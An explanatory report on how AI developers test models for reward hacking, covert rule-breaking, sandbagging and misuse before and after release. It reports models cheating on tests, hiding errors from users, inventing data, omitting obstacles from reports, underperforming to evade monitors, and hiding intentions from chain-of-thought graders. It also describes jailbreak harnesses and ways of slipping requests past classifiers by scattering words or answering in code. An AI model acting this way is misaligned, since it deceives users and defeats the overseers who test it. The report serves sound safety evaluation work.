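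Anthropic has tested what happens without such checks. In a study from August 2026, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. The resulting model, named Hacker Opus, cheated on many tests, including a replica of the conditions in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. It behaved badly when the situation resembled a graded test. On requests that had nothing to do with hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the regular model and refused to help with a terrorist plot, so an assessor who ran only an ordinary refusal test would have found nothing wrong with it.

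Outsiders can measure reward hacking in finished models. The security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios that offered a way to cheat. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports cheating rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The spread suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal, but outsiders can't tell from these results which training tasks or graders caused the difference.

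### Comparing checkpoints and stopping a run

A model can get worse in one respect while it improves in others. For example, training on mathematics might weaken its refusals, and a developer who tests only the final model won't know when that happened. A developer who runs the same tests on successive checkpoints can narrow the change down to one stretch of training.

The tests have to be large enough to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose testers draw 400 fresh requests for each checkpoint and failures rise from 8 (2%) to 16 (4%). That rise is about 1.7 standard errors, which could be chance. With 2,000 requests per checkpoint, the same percentage-point rise would be about 3.7 standard errors and very unlikely to be chance.

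Earlier checkpoints may also reveal reasoning that later ones leave out. OpenAI found an increase in what it calls metagaming, a model's reasoning about how people might be grading or overseeing it. It recommends studying metagaming throughout training because it may not stay visible in the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now measures during training how easily monitors can detect unsafe behaviour, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to release.

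Tests like these protect people only if a bad result can stop the run. OpenAI tightened its rules in August 2026 after the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack capabilities (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Under the new procedure, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects the responsible teams to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The activity could therefore continue for about an hour even if everyone kept to the schedule. The September guidelines go further and recommend a system that can pause a run automatically.

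OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. This shows that the company will sometimes accept a costly delay. Outsiders can check a stopping rule more easily if the company writes down the threshold before it knows the result, because staff could otherwise change the threshold to suit the schedule.

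### Why graders should not read the chain of thought

A chain of thought can be good evidence of what a model is doing. If a model writes that it will fake a test result and then does so, a monitor can catch it. If the grader also penalises such statements during training, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it. The second change may be easier to learn, and it leaves nothing in the chain of thought for the monitor to find. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, published by OpenAI researchers in March 2025, showed that a model penalised for thinking about cheating learned to hide its intention and often went on cheating.

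The usual rule is therefore that automated graders may score a model's answers and actions but must not see its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, includes this rule in its non-binding guidelines. As The Indian Express paraphrases it, the rule is meant to avoid training models to evade monitoring. OpenAI also argues in the paper that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, an "aspirational north star".

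Companies have already accidentally broken the rule against grading a model's chain of thought during training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines a case at OpenAI in which some graders could see the chains of thought of recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI discovered the error only after building a program to search past training runs for it. Redwood, which researches ways to control AI systems, adds that Anthropic made the same mistake in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

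OpenAI concluded that the error had probably done little damage. The graders' access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and OpenAI's general measure of how well monitors could read the models stayed fairly constant. Redwood mostly agreed and said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about the models.

The remaining concern is rare statements that an average score would miss. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the attempts that the faulty grader scored, and the grader marked down only those. That would be about 15 in every million attempts overall. In a very large training run, even this might teach the model to leave such statements out without visibly changing the general measure. Redwood put the chance that the model had learned to hide something so serious at perhaps 3%, but the published evidence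 could not rule it out.

Even if graders never see a model's reasoning, training may still make that reasoning less useful as evidence. Redwood notes that rewards for a model's answers can also affect how it reasons, and that models trained on the output of older models may inherit their habits. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can make a model better able to control what its chain of thought contains. Better base models could also solve more problems without writing any reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they grow more capable.

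### Training against covert behaviour

Training a model not to break rules secretly is harder than training it to refuse dangerous questions, because the grader may not notice the failure. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI published a study of whether training could reduce secret rule-breaking. They used deliberative alignment to teach two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, a written specification that forbade covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. They compared each model before and after this training on 26 evaluations.

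| Measure | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13.0% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning that mentions being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions fell about thirtyfold in both models but still occurred in five of the 26 evaluations for o3 and four for o4-mini. In some of these cases the model did not mention the specification, and in others it discussed the specification but broke it anyway, sometimes after misquoting it to justify the action.

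The rise in test awareness makes the improvement harder to interpret. Editing the models' reasoning showed that awareness of being tested itself reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use. If the extra awareness prevented a covert action every time it appeared, it could account for 2.2 points of o3's 12.6-point fall and 4.6 points of o4-mini's 8.4-point fall. The true share could be larger, because this estimate leaves out awareness that the models did not write down.

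Both models are now old, and newer ones have shown similar problems. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour. According to Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, one concerned GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote notes during its development reminding itself to hide errors from users. Some notes told it to invent missing data or cover up mismatched versions of source material. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models* says this happened during training and adds that the model made up historical data to cover its mistakes.

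Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports OpenAI's statement that models often followed such instructions to hide mistakes. The notes therefore did affect what users would have been told. The six cases show that this behaviour can arise in the training of a leading model, but OpenAI said they do not indicate how often it happens, so they cannot be compared with the failure rates in the anti-scheming study.

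### What an outsider can check

An outsider can compare a published specification with what the model does. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution for Claude, and both describe how the models should treat dangerous requests and conflicting instructions. A tester can write requests that the model should and shouldn't fulfil under a given rule, such as the farmer's question and the anthrax question, and send each one many times. Two people should judge the replies separately, since some apparent violations will turn out to be disagreements about what the rule means.

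The tests should include long conversations and tasks in which the model uses tools. Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that refusal rates on single prompts may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A tester using a public account still cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model's training or from a filter.

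Better access helps to separate them. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced models, received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. If "railfree" means that OpenAI removed some controls, comparing the two versions could show how much those controls contribute. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication.

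None of this can confirm a claim about how the company trained the model. To check that no grader read the chain of thought, an auditor needs the code that assembles each grader's input and the logs of what the graders received. A written policy would not have exposed OpenAI's mistake, because the company did not know that its graders were receiving the chain of thought. If a faulty grader scored 1.5% of attempts, a random sample of 200 complete records would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the error affected only 0.01% of attempts, the auditor would need about 30,000 records for the same chance, so searching all the logs automatically makes more sense.

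Both methods work only if the logs are complete and unaltered. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can edit them later. That would help, but an auditor would still have to check that every grader and training run was included. With checkpoints from before and after a suspect stretch of training, the auditor could then test whether the error had changed the model. The blog thezvi describes agreements from November 2026 under which METR is to receive checkpoints and training records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research is to examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions.

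Without such access, a reviewer's conclusion can depend heavily on trust in the company, as Redwood's review shows. Redwood's reviewer found OpenAI's case reasonable on the assumption that any missing information would support the company. The review says that a reader who instead assumed OpenAI had selected its evidence to look good would find the post "absolutely not convincing". OpenAI answered Redwood's most important questions by adding information to the post, but it did not disclose the scale of the reinforcement learning, which is commercially sensitive. That figure would help determine whether there was enough training for a very small error in the rewards to matter.

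## Testing a model before release and deciding whether to release it

Nobody knows in advance how much data filtering and refusal training will reduce the danger from a model. So the developer tests the model before release to estimate the remaining danger, then decides whether to sell it, restrict it or hold it back.

### From a named harm to a decision

Testing begins with a specific harm, because nobody can test for danger in general. Suppose a developer fears that criminals could use its model to break into well-defended computer networks. The developer works out who might try and what they cannot do without the model. It sets a threshold, the level of ability at which the model would make such break-ins much more likely. Testers measure the model's ability with the controls off. If the model reaches the threshold, they switch the controls on and attack them as a criminal would. The developer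 estimates the remaining risk and compares it with the level it has said it will accept.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, uses two thresholds called High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a Critical model it requires safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

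- It can find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws the software's makers don't know about, of every severity level in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a general goal.

Words like "many", "hardened" and "sufficiently" leave a lot to judgement. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. To quantify the remaining risk, they would need to know how many people will attempt misuse, how often they will get past the controls, and how often the model's help will make an attack succeed that would otherwise have failed. Tests before release provide evidence on the last two, but evidence on the number of people who will try has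 to come from other sources, such as police or intelligence reports.

### Why one test needs the controls off and the other needs them on

| | Capability evaluation | Safeguard evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | What the model can do for someone who meets no resistance | How much resistance a misuser meets |
| Controls | Off | On, as in the product |
| The tester's job | Help the model do its best | Get past the controls |
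| Effect of a half-hearted test | The model looks weaker than it is | The controls look stronger than they are |

A careless tester makes the model look safer in both cases. A low score on a single test with the controls on is also ambiguous, because the model may lack the knowledge or may have refused to share it.

When a model refuses test questions, its score can understate what it knows. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for organisations it approves. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model at the time, and differs only in the limits on its answers and the list of permitted users. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and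 scored 78.3%.

OpenAI treats 80% on this test as a sign of High capability, and both scores are below that. OpenAI therefore also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, which put GPT-Rosalind-6 at 85.0%. This probably credits the model with some answers it didn't know, but for a safety threshold, overestimating capability is better than underestimating it.

Testing each layer of controls separately can expose a weakness that doesn't show up in tests of the complete product. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, received several versions of one GPT-6.2 Astra checkpoint before the model's release in November. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one version with the biological classifiers off, a "railfree" version that also lacked the model's own biological safeguards, and others with every production control on.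 One benchmark consisted of requests for help with evading screening, presumably the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. The production versions refused every request, but an early version with only the classifiers off rarely refused, so nearly all the refusals had depended on the classifiers. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even with the classifiers off.

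### Getting the model's best performance

Elicitation means drawing out the best performance a model is capable of. A tester who does it badly gets a low score and cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the test setup held it back. The setup matters most when a model works through many steps with software tools, because the model then depends on a harness, the program that gives it tools, stores its progress and lets it retry failed actions.

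OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) gives two examples of how the test setup can change a model's score. GPT-5.5 did better on simulated computer networks when its harness used compaction, which condenses the record of a long task so that the important parts still fit in the model's input. A tester whose harness lacked this feature would have underestimated the model. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt on its own simulated networks, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. A score from such a test is a lower bound on the model's ability, and OpenAI recommends that reports describe it as one.

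A low success rate can also be falsely reassuring when attempts are cheap. If an attempt to exploit a software flaw costs $20 and works 1% of the time, one success costs $2,000 on average, which a criminal group could easily afford. OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost per success where testers can measure it.

Finding a model's limits and comparing models can require different harnesses. METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete. Within each batch of results, it uses the same tasks, scoring method and small set of harnesses for every model. This makes the differences between models easier to trust, but an individual model might do better with a harness built for it. A reader who wants to know whether a model crosses a danger threshold needs results from the harness that works best for that model. OpenAI asks outside testers of its models to run at least a baseline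 through Codex, its coding agent, since many users will have the same tool.

Attackers build harnesses too. In tests of GPT-5.5, UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the controls that works on many requests. It got the model to produce prohibited cyber content for all the malicious questions OpenAI had provided. The testers used Codex to write a harness that inserted the jailbreak into the conversation and reapplied it whenever the system blocked a request. A test in which people only typed prompts by hand would have missed how well this works. OpenAI warns that tests can also overstate the danger if testers get a much larger budget than any plausible attacker.

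### What 500 failed attacks leave open

Suppose testers attack a system 500 times with its controls on and never get a harmful answer. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as 3/500, or 0.6% per attempt. At that rate, someone trying to misuse the system would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts (1 − 0.994²⁰⁰).

The 70% is an upper limit, and the true figure may be far lower. But 500 failed attempts cannot distinguish a system that nobody will ever break from one that a patient person will probably break in an afternoon. To bring the limit for 200 attempts down to 5%, testers would have to show that the success rate per attempt is below about 0.026%, which takes roughly 11,700 failed attempts with no successes.

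The number of attempts a misuser gets also matters. If each attempt has a 0.6% chance of success, ten attempts give a 6% chance of at least one success and 50 give 26%. Closing an account after ten suspicious requests therefore greatly reduces this risk, provided the misuser cannot open another.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Some requests may fail however often a misuser rewords them, so 200 attempts are little better than one. But someone who finds a universal jailbreak can expect it to keep working until the company notices. A misuser also has to recognise a useful answer. Someone attacking software can run the code to see whether it works, but a novice with 200 laboratory protocols may not know which is right.

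### Models that recognise a test

A model could score badly on a capability test because it is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by making it clear that a high score might get the model's knowledge removed or its release blocked. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 still answered nearly everything correctly. But its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of these samples, compared with none in the versions without that pressure. As in Apollo's earlier tests of covert behaviour, that awareness makes the result weaker evidence that the model wouldn't sandbag.

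Sandbagging could be harder to catch in newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra disclosed that the model could underperform in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. This shows that the model has the ability, but is little evidence of whether it would use it unprompted. According to the GPT-6.2 Astra system card, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* on the blog thezvi, that model showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

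Testers disagreed about GPT-6.2 Astra's biology capabilities, which complicates a release decision. On OpenAI's own tests for High capability, the model scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra. Sequitur Research, an outside tester, found large improvements, SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two experts judged the model weak at thinking up threats. thezvi guesses that the model did worse because it detected that it was being tested. That is possible, but the testers used different tasks, which could also explain the disagreement.

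Awareness of a test doesn't always make a model look better than it is. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) covers OpenAI's 3 December post on measuring alignment. In one OpenAI study, models that did more metagaming obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases. OpenAI now combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and with AI agents that search for violations. The agents can find problems that nobody wrote a test for, but their results don't show how often those problems occur in ordinary use.

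Researchers disagree about how much such tests still reveal. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that models are so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching (quoted in NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results apply beyond the settings tested, but he sees fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

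### Faulty tests, leaked answers and the wrong settings

Cheating can inflate a model's capability score. METR's first analysis of GPT-5.4 suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting the tests, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Readers of a report therefore need to know how cheating affected the score, as well as the final score itself.

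Scores also rise if the answers have leaked into the training data or the model can find them online. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because OpenAI worried about leaks, it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI reports that Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have obtained from leaked answers.

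Unpublished results also guard against leaks. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test called Bio-Probe, in which a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. The answers come from 21 experiments that seven academics ran in 2025 or 2026 and have not yet made public. With only 21 items, though, one or two lucky estimates could noticeably change the result.

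Broken test questions usually lower a model's score, which can make a dangerous model look harmless. Some have a wrong answer in the key, some need a missing file, and some are graded on details the question never mentioned. Inflated scores are also harmful, because they may lead a company to restrict useful work unnecessarily. Once a model scores 100%, the test can't show whether a later model is stronger.

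A model may be tested under different settings from those used in the product or in the tests it is compared with. SecureBio's score for GPT-6 Astra on one biology test fell from 61.6% to 59.2% when OpenAI corrected the system card, because the original run had allowed web searches and the runs for other models had not. Astra's published cyber results came from a version for approved defenders, so they overstate what an ordinary customer can get it to do. Such differences are often deliberate. OpenAI (2026) explained in August, after two outside tests had let models act beyond their intended boundaries, that some evaluations lower the safeguards to measure underlying ability.

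### Whether a good score predicts real harm

The harm people fear is someone making a dangerous virus in a laboratory, which even a flawless test of biological knowledge does not measure. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the connection between the two directly. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI along with the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial was closer to a capability evaluation than to a test of the public products.

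Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless stand-ins. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy.

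Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the tasks. Hong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any single task either. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded.

The trial could detect only very large effects because fewer people succeeded than Hong and colleagues had planned for, which was about 19% without AI and 40% with it. A trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. In an analysis they chose afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These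 results make a huge benefit from these models unlikely, but are consistent with a modest benefit or none.

The records help explain why models that beat experts on written tests helped novices so little. Experts write those tests in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Within that group, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows hand movements that are hard to describe in text.

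The trial is weaker evidence about today's risk. Its models are much older than GPT-6 Astra, and people may have become better at using such models since. Participants did not have to obtain materials or equip a laboratory, as a real attacker would. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

A trial like this is also too slow to use in deciding whether to release a particular model. The last session took place in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, after the companies had moved on to newer models. Trials could still help calibrate the faster tests. Researchers could run written tests and a laboratory trial on the same models, learn which test scores predict success in the laboratory, and set thresholds accordingly.

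### What companies did with the results in 2026

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). In later tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when someone opened a file. It also found a way for an ordinary user of a hardened operating system to gain full control. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and released it two days later.

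A Critical rating led to delays and restrictions but didn't prevent a release. OpenAI postponed parts of the development, strengthened its controls and limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. It based its case for release on these controls. In one set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% got past Astra's own refusals, though classifiers and monitoring should catch some of those.

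In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Neither of the conditions for a Critical cyber rating covers these faults. It is encouraging that OpenAI was willing to shelve a commercially valuable model over them anyway, but an outsider could not have predicted the decision from the cyber threshold.

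The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. It was also the first model OpenAI released to outsiders with a High rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Tests had found problems with this model too. According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi, it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports to users. Its resistance to jailbreaks had also fallen, and OpenAI adjusted what the model refuses in response. OpenAI evidently found these faults tolerable, unlike those of GPT-6.1 Astra, but a reader would need comparable scores for both models to see what threshold it applied.

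The release also shows why readers should distinguish a model's capabilities from who can access them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* noted that OpenAI had limited its most capable cyber model to vetted security teams, then sold models with comparable capabilities to the public two weeks later. PYMNTS concluded that banks must assume attackers have the same tools as their defenders. That conclusion is right if the controls fail but goes too far if they work, because OpenAI planned to offer the version with reduced cyber refusals only to a small, separately approved group.

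Companies can also change their rules for acting on test results. In 2026, Anthropic removed a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anyone checking whether a company kept its commitments therefore needs the version of the policy that applied on the day of the decision.

### What outsiders can repeat

Anyone with a public account can test the product as sold. They can send it prohibited requests, try known jailbreaks, count how often it refuses harmless questions, and run published benchmarks with their own harnesses and budgets. They could also repeat the trial by Hong and colleagues with the public product to measure how much it helps a novice when the controls are on. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that outside researchers usually have only this kind of access.

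Testing through a public account can give a misleading picture of the controls. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk. A tester who sends hundreds of dangerous requests may well be placed in that group and measure stronger controls than a misuser faces on the first day. Testers can reduce the problem by recording when the answers change and, if the company permits it, by spreading their requests over several new accounts.

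Testers with only public access cannot measure what a model could do without its controls. For that, they need a version with refusals and classifiers turned off. They also need versions with individual safeguards turned off, to find out which ones are effective, and the raw chain of thought, to look for signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests). For a closed-weight model, only the developer can provide this access, so it decides who gets it and for how long. NPR reports that SecureBio had four business days with Astra.

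Outside testers with special access can still reach different conclusions. According to thezvi, UK AISI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier of cyber capability, while the security company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Both can be right, since a model can be among the best without improving on its predecessor. To tell whether such results conflict, a reader needs to know each tester's tasks, harness, budget and model version. The version matters because a model can change during testing. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, reported preliminary findings four days later and got updated versions on 6 November. Its early finding that refusals were missing no longer held for the updated version.

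## Filtering, monitoring and restricting the use of a deployed model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can control how people use it after release. The developer can check who is asking, block questions and answers, keep records and close accounts.

### One request through a hosted service

Suppose a user wants instructions for growing anthrax bacteria in bulk. They expect the service to block the question, so they scatter its words through computer code and ask the model to put them together and answer.

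The service first checks the account. If the company has already banned this person and recognises them, the service blocks the request, however well disguised it is. If the company has marked the account as higher risk, the service can apply stricter rules to everything the user asks. This check does not stop misuse by someone with a clean record.

Next, an input classifier scores the question before the model starts to answer. If it blocks a plainly harmful request, the company uses no computing power on an answer. It may not flag this question, because each fragment looks like ordinary code.

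The model then has to reconstruct the question from the fragments to answer it, so its refusal training may lead it to refuse a request that the input classifier missed. But jailbreaks are designed to defeat that training.

If the model starts to answer, an output classifier scores the text as it appears. The user can disguise the question, but a useful answer has to contain real instructions, which the classifier can detect without access to the question. It can miss an answer that uses code words, such as one that calls the ingredients food flavourings.

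The service also logs the exchange. Programs and staff review the logs later, usually too late to hold back the first answer, but they can compare many conversations and catch someone who asks for one innocent-looking piece of a plan each day. OpenAI reports that for GPT-6 Astra it improved how its safeguards handle context from several conversations and widened the context its monitoring covers for high-risk users.

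If reviewers conclude that the user is dangerous, the company can suspend the account. This also blocks later requests from that account that every filter would have missed. But the user keeps any answers they already have, and can open another account unless the service checks identities.

### Anthropic's classifiers of January 2025

Anthropic has published detailed tests of its filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built them from a "constitution", a list of subjects to block or allow. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes questions and answers on each subject. The company then translates and rewords them, wraps them in known jailbreaks, and trains the classifiers on the results. When a new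 danger appears, the company can extend the list and generate new examples.

Sharma and colleagues ran two kinds of test on two different systems. In one, they invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused many more requests than later versions did.

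The other system was a more practical filter for content about chemical weapons, which the researchers tested automatically. The service refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts kept out of the training data with the filter, compared with 14% without it. The filter raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The evidence that the filters withstand skilled people therefore comes from a different system than the evidence that they are practical to run.

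One participant in the human test seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the error.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by Anthropic researchers, reports two weaknesses in using separate classifiers for questions and answers. Attackers got past the input classifier by scattering a question through harmless text, and past the output classifier by having the model answer in code. These disguises make the answers worse, and two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other. The gap between those two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that do less damage.

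To address this, the researchers built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. A recipe full of food flavourings looks more suspicious when the classifier can also see the request that set up the code. This classifier cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair, so the researchers looked for a cheap way to decide which exchanges it needed to read.

Cunningham and colleagues settled on a linear probe, which uses the activations that the main model produces anyway. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. When the probe's score is high, an exchange classifier also scores the conversation, and the system combines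 the two scores.

The table compares four designs. A serious jailbreak here is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight prohibited questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the earlier pair | Serious jailbreaks found | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
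| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new system costs 3.5% as much to run as the older classifiers. If those classifiers added about 24% to the cost of running the main model, as the 2025 version did, the new system would add a little under 1%.

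The gain in security is less certain. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the design with the probe and found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the detail. But a design only as strong as the earlier pair would have allowed about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, and would still have had a 12% chance of allowing one or none. The prohibited questions, the rewards and the models behind the filters also changed between some of the tests.

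Test results also depend on who does the testing. In the bounty programme, nobody found a jailbreak that got the design with two exchange classifiers to answer all the questions almost fully. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this design, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### What independent testers found

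The UK's AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes progress on some kinds of harmful request, with a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute's testers took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. Needing several hours would deter a casual attacker, but probably not an organised group.

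Hours of human work may also become a poor measure of security as attackers automate. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The research organisation FAR.AI measures security in money instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The highest estimate was more than a hundred times the lowest. An attacker can choose whichever sufficiently capable model is cheapest to jailbreak, so one company's strong filters protect the public less if a capable competitor has weak ones.

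### Why most alarms are false

Serious misuse is rare, so most of the conversations that even an accurate classifier flags will be harmless. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. A quick classifier flags 95% of the harmful ones and 0.1% of the rest. A more thorough classifier then checks the flagged conversations and keeps the flag on 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones.

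| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the quick classifier | 95 | about 10,000 |
| Still flagged after the thorough check | about 90 | about 100 |

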